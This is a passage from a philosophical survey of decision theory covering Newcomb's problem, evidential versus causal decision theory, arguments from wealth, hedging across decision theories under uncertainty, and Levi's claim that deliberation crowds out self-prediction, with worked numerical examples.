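The argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the weather. This is reasonable, because the result depends only on her own credences and utilities and so gives her no new evidence about the rain. The assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where the result is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Even there, an EDT player gains nothing by calculating. If the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not she calculates, the expected value of calculating is at most $990,000 minus its cost, while the expected value of taking one box without calculating is the full $990,000.

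Schwarz calls the result strange and considers two replies. The first is that calculating is a way of reaching a decision, so the woman should compare it with other ways of reaching one, such as trusting her instincts, rather than with carrying an umbrella. Suppose her instincts would pick the better option six times in ten. Trusting them has an expected utility of 0.6 × 77 + 0.4 × 70 = 74.2, so calculating is worthwhile if it lowers her utility by 2 but not if it lowers it by 3. Schwarz mentions models by Joe Halpern that work roughly this way, in which an agent chooses an algorithm before making an ordinary choice.

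This reply may lead to a regress. If she has to choose a method before she can choose an act, she presumably has to choose a method for choosing the method, and so on. Nobody does this, so at some point people must simply choose. But if she can simply choose a method, it is hard to see why she can't simply choose to take the umbrella. Schwarz points out that somebody at a fork in the road does seem to have three options: go left, go right, or sit down and calculate. Schwarz is unconvinced by the reply but doesn't rule out that someone could make it work.

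The second reply is that, in the standard model, an agent who is certain of some facts is also certain of everything that follows from them logically. If the woman knows her own credences and utilities, she already knows which act has the higher expected utility and has no reason to pay to find out. Perfectly rational agents therefore never calculate anything. An agent who needs to calculate falls short of the model, and it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right standard for her. Schwarz concludes that answering the question requires a good model of agents with limited powers of reasoning.

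So a maximiser can often do without calculation, and in the idealised model she always can. The standard still needs a supposition rule, because it has to specify which acts are right, however an agent arrives at them. A player who takes one box on a hunch meets EDT's standard and fails CDT's, though sheMade no calculation with either theory.

One could go further and deny that decision theory is meant to guide anyone. In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson holds that it describes how a certain kind of idealised decider chooses, and that it is useful because the idealisation helps to explain how real people behave. Weatherson thinks people shouldn't try to be more like these ideal deciders, since much of what the deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us. This would explain why a theory could be useful even though shoppers don't fit it exactly. But a theorist would still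 have to decide whether the ideal decider takes one box or two, and a player in front of the boxes would still want to know what to do.

### When the theories agree

An agent who does want guidance may not have to decide which theory is correct, because the theories often recommend the same act. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, sets out the formulas for EDT and CDT side by side. Let S stand for the possible states of the world, described so that the agent's act has no causal effect on which of them is actual. Then:

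EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(S | a) × U(a and S)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(S) × U(a and S)

The two formulas give the same numbers if P(S | a) = P(S) for every state S and every act a, that is, if the act gives no evidence about anything relevant that it doesn't cause.

For example, a commuter can take a train that always needs 40 minutes, or a bus that needs 30 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a traffic jam. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a jam. One more bus passenger won't cause a jam, and if her choice is no evidence of one either, both theories use the same 20 per cent. Counting each minute as −1:

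EU(bus) = 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−70) = −38

EU(train) = −40

She should take the bus, and she doesn't need a view about Newcomb's problem to know it. An FDT agent would do the same as long as nothing else in the situation depends on the output of her decision procedure. (FDT can part company with both of the others when a predictor shows the player what is in the boxes before she chooses.)

Now suppose that thousands of other commuters read the same traffic reports and tend to react as she does. If she takes the bus, that is evidence that many of them are on the road too. If her probability of a jam given that she takes the bus is 0.3, EDT gives the bus an expected utility of −42 and recommends the train. If her overall probability of a jam is still 0.2, CDT gives the bus −38 and recommends it. The correlation has to be fairly strong to change EDT's recommendation. EDT favours the bus as long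 as the probability of a jam given that she takes it is below 0.25, so the two theories can assign the bus different expected utilities and both recommend it.

Philosophers dispute how often the condition fails. Gallow's review gives the example of a voter who, by going to the polls, gains evidence that people like her are also going, and so that her candidate will win, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference. Similarly, a Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence that God has already chosen her for heaven. Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection, denies that realistic cases like these divide EDT from CDT. He argues that people can usually find out beforehand whatever their choice would reveal, and that once they have, the choice gives them no further evidence. This argument resembles the tickle defence in the smoking case. Huttegger partly supports it, arguing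 that rational deliberation removes the disagreement in more cases than philosophers had thought, though not in all.

Even somebody who thinks CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem might keep using it, because such problems are rare and the expected loss is negligible. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* challenges this reasoning with a choice in which a CDT agent voluntarily hands over money to somebody else and loses on average. If such choices are possible, other people have an incentive to present CDT agents with them, so their current rarity offers little protection.

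Believing the right theory also doesn't guarantee that an agent knows what to do. As *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* points out, a theory specifies which acts are rational given her credences and utilities, and she may be unsure what those are. An agent who is certain that CDT is correct but can't tell how much she dislikes being late may still not know whether to take the bus. How she should act when she is unsure of the theory itself is a separate problem.

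### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Where the theories disagree, an agent could try to avoid the philosophy by asking which players end up with the most money. David Lewis, a two-boxer, named this challenge in his short 1981 article *Why Ain'cha Rich?* In it, one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart, since two-boxers foreseeably tend to leave with far less.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out two versions of the argument for taking one box. With a 90% accurate predictor, the expected return is $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. The first version adds the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Here "expected return" means the average return for people who make that choice, which is the quantity agents maximise under EDT, so a CDT agent will reject the premise.

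EDT players end up richer on average, and according to the better version of the argument, the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

Lewis gives the standard causalist answer. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million, because it was not in the box when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Wells supports this answer with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for players with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed player who takes only the opaque box gets rich, and a green-eyed player who takes both gets $1,000. The green-eyed player has done as well as she could, while the blue-eyed player has thrown away $1,000 and is richer only because the observer offered more.

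On Wells's view, wealth is a good sign of rationality only if everyone has had the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and every player can pay $3,000 for the box or take it for nothing. On average, players who take it for nothing gain $1,000 and players who pay lose $2,000. Since they all had the same options, the poorer group is choosing badly. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* defends a related causalist idea, that the mark of a rational agent is how much wealth she creates in the long run, not how much she has.

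The comparison with eye colour is also the reply's weak point. Nobody chooses her eye colour, and it has nothing to do with how she makes decisions. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to something about the player that also leads her to take one box or two. A causalist treats this as part of her circumstances, since she can't change it now. A one-boxer can answer that the way she decides is exactly what we should evaluate.

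Lewis argued that this exchange was a standoff. Causalists believe that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality requires. Lewis tested this by imagining a predictor that leaves the million only for players it expects to make the choice EDT forbids.

- If EDT forbids taking one box, then taking one box is strong evidence of a million. But in that case EDT recommends it.
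- If EDT forbids taking both boxes, then taking both is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends that.
- If EDT forbids neither, there is no million whatever the player does, so taking both is better by $1,000 and EDT forbids taking one.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so such a predictor cannot exist. A player who accepts EDT can therefore consistently deny that rational people might foreseeably end up poor in this way, while a causalist can consistently keep believing it.

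### Cases in which EDT loses

Lewis's result does not mean that EDT agents always do best. Wells added a predictor and a signal light to the game with the cheque and the bill, so that EDT agents would pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, because they know that if they looked, they would buy the box whatever they saw. They lose $1,000 on average, while CDT agents look at the light, take the box for nothing and gain $1,000. Arif Ahmed disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, arguing that Wells's story could describe four different decision problems and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in all of them. Part of his objection is that the two kinds of agent start with different evidence about what they will do later.

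Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game that avoids the complaint. The player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed, using what the player said. The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would say for each result. If her answer tells the demon nothing, or takes it by surprise, it guesses at random. The player's winnings are:

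| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" if the coin lands heads, so the theories differ only when it lands tails. A player who always says "up" reveals nothing about the coin, so after tails she gets the average of 40 and 28, which is 34. If she instead says "down" after tails, she reveals the result to the demon but gets 44. An EDT player therefore says "down", and her average over the whole game is (40 + 44) ÷ 2 = 42.

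Causal theories disagree about this case. On a version that Gallow defends, the player adds up what she would get from each answer after tails under the demon's two possible predictions. "Up" gives her 34 if the demon predicted "up" and 40 if it predicted "down", a total of 74. "Down" gives her 22 and 44, a total of 66. So she always says "up", the demon always has to guess at random, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

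Weatherson concludes only that supporters of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches, not that EDT is wrong. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, EDT players would end up richer. Yet that prize is available only after heads, where both theories recommend the same choice, so it is irrelevant to the choice on which they differ. Other causal theories also recommend the same choices as EDT in this game, so it doesn't test EDT against CDT as a whole.

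### Theories that put success first

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't carry over to other cases, but thinks we should still choose between theories by their results. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies the treatment and controls for everything else. The answer in Newcomb's problem depends on what one varies.

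An experimenter could hold the contents of the boxes fixed, have some players take one box and others take both, and find that taking both always adds $1,000. She could instead give each player a decision theory before the predictor makes its forecast, and players whose theory favours one box would then tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone who thinks in causal terms can still favour one box if she thinks theories are the right thing to test.

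The results of the second experiment don't always match EDT's advice. In the smoking case, neither smoking nor adopting a theory that permits it affects who has the lesion, so agents whose theory recommends giving up smoking lose a pleasure and get cancer just as often.

Greene also rejects the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons and whether or not the choice is rational. Greene does exclude cases such as a demon who kills anyone who believes CDT, much as a pharmacist would ignore a trial in which somebody poisoned all the patients who took the drug. Greene's idealised tests give the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning power. For people with neither the time nor the ability to calculate perfectly, the experimenter can include those limits and see which theory does best. Calculation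 can then be compared with instinct, though the experimenter still has to choose which decision problems to include.

The difficulty is to turn the idea into a rule. Greene examines three attempts:

- David Gauthier's rule is to perform an act if it belongs to a plan that it would have maximised expected utility to follow at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem the best plan is to take one box if the earlier time is before the prediction, and to take both if it is after. The rule doesn't specify which time to use.
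- Edward McClennen's rule is to carry out the plans one has actually resolved on. This helps a player who resolved to take one box before the prediction, but not one who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes.
- Christopher Meacham's rule is to follow the plan one would have chosen with one's initial credences, before having any evidence. On a causal reading, the best plan depends on how likely it is that the prediction has already happened, and it is hard to see what probability somebody with no evidence should give to that.

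Greene thinks FDT may avoid the last problem because it replaces questions about time and causation with questions about the output of the agent's procedure, but suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says an experiment would then measure the success of whatever produced her, not of her decision theory.

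### What counts as doing better

Greene's two experiments use the same game and payoffs but favour different choices. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) object more generally to choosing a decision theory by its performance. They argue that people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what it means to perform better when the outcome is uncertain, so performance can't settle the matter neutrally. The paper examines four possible meanings of "winning".

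Maximising utility might mean never following a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another. Almost everyone accepts this requirement, but it rules out very little. An agent can avoid sure losses without using precise probabilities, and the requirement doesn't settle which credences she should have or how she should make decisions.

Maximising utility might mean doing well in the long run. A learner who keeps trying strategies and repeats those that succeed can approach the best possible results, but only if she gets enough attempts and can see how each one turned out. Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly concerned with decisions about the distant future, where neither condition holds.

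A third possibility is to rely on whatever has worked before. Past success is a reason to expect more of it only if the same causes are still at work, and an agent needs a reason besides past success to believe that they are. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, proves that an agent who learns in this way ends up following EDT, so the policy isn't neutral between decision theories. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, she would notice that she got the million when she took one box and would keep taking one. A CDT agent could accept the same records and still argue that the first agent would have had $1,000 more each time if she had taken both.

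Finally, people sometimes say that a theory "wins" because it recommends what already seems right to them, as someone might say of a theory that advises the homeowner not to pay after the letter about termites. Clifton and DiGiovanni regard this as an intuition about the case, not a measurement of performance. They think people have to choose between theories by asking which principles they find compelling in themselves, as they do in ethics.

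## Acting while unsure which theory is right

A player who finds both arguments about Newcomb's problem persuasive has no settled decision theory, but she still has to take one box or two. She could follow whichever theory she thinks is more likely to be correct. Or she could treat her doubt as she would doubt about the weather, and consider how much she stands to lose under each theory.

### Weighting the theories by credence

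Nozick raised the second idea in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, and MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, made it into a rule. For each act, the agent multiplies the expected utility under each theory by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

V(a) = P(EDT) × EU under EDT + P(CDT) × EU under CDT

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The player has a credence of 0.1 in EDT and 0.9 in CDT, and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty.

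V(one box) = 0.1 × $990,000 + 0.9 × $500,000 = $549,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $11,000 + 0.9 × $501,000 = $452,000

So she takes one box, although she is 90 per cent confident in a theory that forbids it. EDT puts one box $979,000 ahead and CDT puts both boxes only $1,000 ahead. If *p* is her credence in EDT, one box wins when

p × $979,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

This holds when *p* is above 1/980, or about 0.1 per cent. Any credence she has in FDT also counts towards one box.

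MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) note in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that Nozick himself thought both theories had force, and that he meant the weights to measure how much force each had, not how likely it was to be correct. That makes his rule a third theory alongside EDT and CDT, which someone could accept while being certain it is correct. His rule also gives no source for the weights, whereas an agent who uses her credences already has them.

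Nozick also wanted to count what an act symbolises. In his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, he suggests that some antidrug measures may keep their appeal despite evidence that they don't work, because they symbolise reducing drug use. But symbolic value doesn't obviously need a separate weight. If an agent values what an act expresses, she can include that in the utility of its outcomes, whichever theory she applies.

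### How judgements change with the stakes

The main evidence for the weighting rule is that people's judgements about these games seem to depend on the stakes. Suppose the predictor is certain to be right. In one of MacAskill's games, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box. Taking the gum as well seems reckless. In another game, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Here, leaving the transparent box seems reckless. EDT recommends taking one box in both games and CDT recommends taking both boxes in both games, so neither theory fits both judgements. The weighting rule fits both because, in the first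 game, going against CDT's recommendation loses only a stick of gum by CDT's reckoning, and the same is true of EDT in the second.

If the player faces both games at once, under the rule she leaves the gum and takes the visible doses. EDT recommends leaving both transparent boxes and CDT recommends taking both, so she knowingly does something that neither theory recommends. MacAskill accepts this odd result because any other choice risks a million lives for a stick of gum.

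The rule could also explain why many people would take one box but smoke in the lesion case. With the utilities used earlier for that case, not smoking is 5 units better according to EDT, and smoking is 1 unit better according to CDT. The weighting rule favours smoking if the agent's credence in EDT is below 1/6, so somebody with 10 per cent credence in EDT takes one box and smokes. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

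If this explanation is right, the appeal of taking one box is weak evidence for EDT, because even a slight credence in EDT would produce that appeal. A fairer test makes the stakes equal for both theories. Suppose the transparent box holds $10, the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, and the predictor is certain to be right. Each theory then values its favoured choice at $10 more than the alternative. MacAskill used to be a firm one-boxer, but he feels almost no pull towards one box in this case. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold about twenty times as much as the transparent one. He concludes that considerations like these favour CDT.

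Doubt about the facts might explain the same judgements. A player who is certain of CDT can still worry that her choice affects the opaque box, and the worry matters more when the possible prize is large. Schmidtz and Wright note that making the box transparent would remove this worry, and they would then take both boxes. MacAskill replies that his judgement about the first game would be the same if ten thousand lives were at stake instead of the gum. For doubt about the facts to justify that judgement under CDT, the player would need a credence above 1 per cent that her choice affects the box, and some people may well have a credence that high when asked to imagine a perfect predictor.

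### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues use the weighting idea to argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is nearly sure that CDT is correct. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the player wants to save as many lives as possible.

EU(one box) under EDT = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

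EU(both boxes) under EDT = 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives

According to EDT, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives, while according to CDT, taking both is better by 1 life. A player with 1 per cent credence in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT should take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1.

The wager then brings in other agents. The universe may contain a great many, now or in the future, who reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. Her taking one box would be evidence that they do too. Under EDT she counts the extra lives they would save, but under CDT she doesn't, because she has no influence on them. Suppose her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to EDT's side. EDT's lead has to reach 99 lives to balance CDT, which takes (99 − 8.8) ÷ 0.088 = 1,025 other agents.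 MacAskill and colleagues think this number is small compared with Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

The argument works equally well with FDT in place of EDT, provided the other agents' choices depend on reasoning like the player's. It doesn't work for a player who cares only about her own winnings.

Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the agents who tend to do the same as her, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would determine her choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the opposites were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and more would still be at stake under EDT than under CDT.

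An infinite universe complicates the comparison, because infinitely many agents would save infinitely many lives whichever way they chose, making the totals equal. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing ever larger regions around the player, and calling an act better if its expected value is higher in every region above a certain size. EDT's lead then grows without limit, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour its recommendation. But they acknowledge that this method conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Moving the same people to different places can reverse the ranking, even if their lives are unchanged.

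The argument can also work for any credence above zero, which is worrying. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging for cases in which the stakes differ greatly and the credences don't, yet their example uses credences of 1 and 99 per cent. One response is to give EDT no credence at all. A forum discussion, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, considers this because an EDT agent pays in cases like the termite letter. A participant objects that this standard might leave no theory with any credence, unless it covers only fair problems. Someone in the discussion also points out that a 0.01 per cent chance of $1,000,000 is worth only $100, less than the $1,000 in the transparent box. That is a good reason for someone with so little credence in EDT to take both boxes in the ordinary game, but it doesn't defeat the wager, because a larger number of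 similar agents can make up for a smaller credence.

### Whether the theories share a scale

The weighting rule compares EDT's $979,000 with CDT's $1,000, which makes sense only if the two sums are in the same unit. In ethics, a common unit is hard to find. If one moral theory counts lives saved and another forbids killing, neither theory determines how many saved lives would offset breaking the prohibition.

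MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT differ only over probabilities, so the agent can use the same utilities with both. This is simple if her utilities come from her moral views or her wish for money. It is harder if they come from a representation theorem, since preferences that fit EDT throughout won't fit CDT. MacAskill and colleagues solve this with Joyce's theorem, in which agents have preferences under different suppositions. Preferences under a single supposition are enough to fix the utilities, so they choose a supposition that is trivially true, such as "either it will rain or it won't". Supposing something the agent already knows changes nothing under either theory, so her utilities are the same under both.

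The assumption of many similar agents favours EDT, but the scale itself doesn't, even though EDT nearly always wins on it. In reply to the possible objection that the scale is rigged, MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which EDT has less at stake than CDT. The visible box holds $10,000 for a good charity, and the opaque box holds either $20,000 for the charity or nothing. The player's evil twin, who always chooses as she does, plays for half these amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. By CDT, taking both boxes is worth $10,000 more than taking only the opaque one. By EDT, taking only the opaque box would be worth $9,600 more without the twin, but his winnings cancel half of that and leave $4,800.

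A causalist might object that EDT's $979,000 measures good news rather than anything the player can bring about. This repeats the argument for CDT, and a player who isn't certain of CDT has already given that argument as much weight as she thinks it deserves.

### Rules for choosing between rules

The weighting rule is itself a decision theory, and it has rivals. Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, an agent follows the theory she thinks is most likely to be correct. The player with 90 per cent credence in CDT would take both boxes under this rule, but only one under the weighting rule.

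One could also hold that her doubts don't matter, and that she ought to do whatever the correct theory recommends, whether or not she knows which that is. MacAskill and colleagues give two cases against this. In the first, the transparent box is empty. The options are then equally good under CDT, while taking one box is much better under EDT, so anyone with the slightest credence in EDT seems to have a reason to take one box and no reason to take both. In the second, the player in the game with the cure can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct. Under either theory, buying the book is worse than making the recommended choice straight away, but with lives at stake it seems reckless not to buy it.

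Even someone who accepts the weighting rule still needs a supposition rule, because her act might be evidence about which theory is correct. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who thinks that what typical people do in Newcomb's problem is good evidence about how one ought to choose, and that she is typical. Her credence is 51 per cent in EDT and 49 per cent in CDT. It would be 52 and 48 if she took one box, and 40 and 60 if she took both. The expected numbers of lives saved, in millions, are roughly:

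| | Under EDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 2 | 2 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 3 |

Taking one box is worth 2 whatever her credences are. If she weights the theories by her present credences, as a causalist would, taking both boxes is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, so she takes one. If she uses the credences she would have after each act, as an evidentialist would, taking both is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so she takes both. EDT and CDT therefore also disagree about how to weight the theories, and their usual recommendations are reversed.

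If Sophie can be unsure whether EDT or CDT is right, she can also be unsure which weighting rule to use. She would then need a rule for that doubt, another for any doubt about the new rule, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that somebody can solve it.

Philip Trammell has proposed a way to end the regress without the agent ever becoming certain of a rule at any level. Suppose each rule gives an act a score, and whenever the rules at one level disagree, every rule at the next level gives a score strictly between their lowest and highest. The range of scores then narrows at each level. Trammell proves that it narrows to a single number if the agent considers finitely many rules and has the same credences in them at every level, and if each rule scores every act and responds smoothly to small changes.

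Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. An agent has a credence of one half in each of two rules for valuing it. The first takes the average, and the second, which is more cautious, takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case.

| Level | Average | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |

At level 2, each rule takes the two scores from level 1 as its inputs. Both columns approach 1/3, so the act's value to her is 1/3.

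The proof requires every rule to compromise between the theories' scores, and some rules don't. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent credence, at every level, in judging acts by their worst case. An act that has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1, and is otherwise worth nothing, then ends up with a score of zero, because its average falls by another 1 per cent at each level. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise either, since it adopts one theory's score. Trammell also assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act, which sets aside the dispute between EDT and CDT. The result shows that an endless series of doubts can still lead to a definite choice, but it doesn't settle how many boxes Sophie should take.

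Another way to stop the regress is to say that one of the rules applies to every agent, whatever she believes about it. Anyone who says this about the weighting rule has to explain why that rule, rather than CDT or EDT, applies to everyone.

### Hedging and switching

A player can hedge by giving weight to both theories at once, or switch by following one theory now and the other later. Switching can cost her money whatever is in the boxes.

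Suppose the predictor has already made its forecast and filled the opaque box or left it empty. The player reasons as an evidentialist but fears that she will weaken and take both boxes. Somebody offers to lock the transparent box for $500 so that she can't take it. By her present reasoning, the lock gives her an expected $989,500 instead of $11,000, so she buys it. (A lock bought before the forecast could have influenced the forecast.) A minute later, she comes to accept the causal argument. The lock now seems to her only to keep her from $1,000, so she pays the seller another $500 to remove it and takes both boxes.

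| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes at once | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one box at once | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Buy the lock, then take one box | $999,500 | −$500 |
| Buy the lock, pay to remove it, then take both | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Whatever the opaque box holds, she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had taken both boxes at once. Each payment was reasonable under the theory she was using at the time, but together they used up all the money in the transparent box.

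She might have avoided the loss by predicting her own behaviour. Hansson, in *Uncertainty and Control*, distinguishes a planner who controls her later choices from one who doesn't. The first can treat a series of choices as a single decision, while the second should consider how she may actually act later. If the player had foreseen that she would have the lock removed, she would have known that buying it was no sign that she would take one box. She could then have kept her $500, or looked for a lock that cost more than $1,000 to remove.

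Hedging also protects her, as long as her credences stay the same. With a credence of 10 per cent in EDT, she takes one box without needing a lock. If the box were already locked, paying to open it and taking both would gain her $500 under CDT and lose her $979,500 under EDT. The weighted result is 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $979,500 = −$97,500, so she would leave it locked. But if her credence in EDT fell below about 0.05 per cent, she would pay to open it, like the player who switches.

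The loss comes from the combination of choices and is no evidence against either theory. It can also happen in reverse. A player who starts as a causalist could pay $500 for a device that forces her to take both boxes, become an evidentialist, and pay another $500 to get out of it and take one. She would end up $1,000 worse off than if she had simply taken one box. Changing one's mind between the two payments is not always irrational. If a good new argument has persuaded the player, the second payment is her best option by her new standard, since the first $500 is gone whatever she does. A player who expects to change her mind and buys the device anyway is harder to defend.

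An agent who always follows CDT can also lose money in some games, but that is a separate objection to CDT itself. Sjölander proposes comparing the theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get the whole population to follow a given theory. The player with the lock follows neither theory from start to finish, so her loss doesn't count against either of them on this measure.

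## Predicting one's own choice while making it

The player who bought the lock could have saved her money by predicting what she would do a minute later. Few philosophers object to predicting a later choice, but predicting a choice while making it is more puzzling and can seem to involve a contradiction, even when nobody else has predicted anything.

The woman in the umbrella example knows that carrying her umbrella has an expected utility of 77 and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 70. She also knows that she always maximises expected utility, so she can work out that she will carry it. But if she is already certain of that, it is hard to see how she can still be choosing between two options.

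An option is *admissible* if it is available and the agent's theory permits her to choose it. The general argument is then:

1. The agent knows her own credences and utilities, so she knows which options are admissible.
2. She is certain that she will choose an admissible option.
3. She can deliberate only among options that she regards as serious possibilities, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules them out.
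4. So every option she deliberates among is admissible.

If this is right, the instruction to choose the best option never rules out any option, because by the time the woman applies it, carrying the umbrella is her only one.

### Levi's weak and strong theses

Isaac Levi summed up the conflict in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The predictions he had in mind are *act credences*, an agent's degrees of belief that she will perform the acts she is now deciding about. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two theses:

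- The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent should regard each of her options as a serious possibility.
- The strong thesis is that she should have no act credences at all, apart from being certain that she will choose exactly one of the options.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, had stated the weak thesis as a ban on credences of exactly 0 or 1 about one's own acts. Levi prefers to state it in terms of possibility, because an event can have a probability of zero without being impossible. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads doesn't settle at one half is zero, but it is still possible.

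Both theses concern only the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows that other people can predict it and that she can predict her own later choices. He accepts the argument's third premise, which is the weak thesis, and uses the strong thesis to avoid the conclusion. An agent with no act credences isn't certain that she will choose an admissible option, so the second premise is false of her.

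### A bet on one's own choice

Levi defends the strong thesis by using bets to argue that act credences, if an agent had them, would turn into certainty. Someone who would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains has a *betting rate* of 0.7 for rain, and decision theorists often take this rate to be her credence.

Suppose somebody offers the woman a bet that returns 10 units of utility if she carries the umbrella. She can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet, so she now has four options. Their expected utilities depend on the price of the bet.

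| | Price 9 | Price 10 | Price 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella and take the bet | 78 | 77 | 76 |
| Carry the umbrella and refuse the bet | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Leave the umbrella and take the bet | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| Leave the umbrella and refuse the bet | 70 | 70 | 70 |

She gains by taking the bet at a price of 9, loses nothing by taking it at 10, and should refuse it at 11. The most she would pay is therefore the full 10 that the bet returns, which makes her betting rate 10 ÷ 10 = 1. Levi's argument then continues:

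- If her betting rate is her credence, she has a credence of 1 that she will carry the umbrella.
- Her highest price is the whole of the stake, not a tiny amount less, so she is absolutely certain and not just almost certain.
- Her certainty rules out leaving the umbrella at home.
- By the weak thesis, leaving it is not one of her options.

The argument also works when several options are tied for best. The agent would then pay the full stake for a bet that she will choose one of them, so she is certain that she won't choose anything worse.

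Levi doesn't claim that this is a logical contradiction, since an agent can consistently think that she has only one option. But rules of rational choice would then always be vacuous, because every available option would be admissible. Levi thinks that a theory of rational choice must sometimes exclude an available option, so he gives up act credences. He stresses that the argument depends on treating credences as betting rates. Without that assumption, an agent could have act credences of some other kind, but she couldn't use them to calculate expected utilities, and Levi considers them useless to her.

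### The zero-probability problem for EDT

Certainty about one's own choice causes a more technical problem for EDT. The usual definition of probability conditional on an act divides by the agent's credence in that act, which is zero if she is certain that she won't perform it. So if the woman is certain that she will carry the umbrella, the probability of rain given that she leaves it is undefined. She can't give leaving it an expected utility, so she can't say that carrying it is better. A CDT agent avoids this problem because she uses the same 0.3 probability of rain for both acts and never divides by the probability of an act.

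Levi's remedy doesn't help an EDT agent who keeps this definition. If she has no credence that she will leave the umbrella, there is no number to divide by. Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the strong thesis in the 1970s, pointed this out and suggested that she could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other credences. Frank Ramsey had remarked in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in the second. For example, the woman can think that rain is 30 per cent likely given that she leaves the umbrella, without any view about how likely she is to leave it. Rabinowicz adds that her credences can have such gaps as long as some complete and consistent set of credences contains the ones she does have.

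This repair is reasonable, but it loses an advantage of the division. The division gave an EDT agent a definite method for supposing that she performs an act, using only credences she already had. If she is certain that she won't perform the act, the laws of probability allow almost any answer about how likely each outcome is given that act, so she needs some further guide to what she should suppose.

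The repair is also harder to apply in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the player thinks that the opaque box is 99 per cent likely to be full given that she takes one box, and 1 per cent likely given that she takes both. Suppose she also thinks that she is 99 per cent likely to take one box given that the box is full, and 1 per cent likely given that it is empty. If *p* is her credence that she will take one box and *f* is her credence that the box is full, then:

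p = 0.99 × f + 0.01 × (1 − f)

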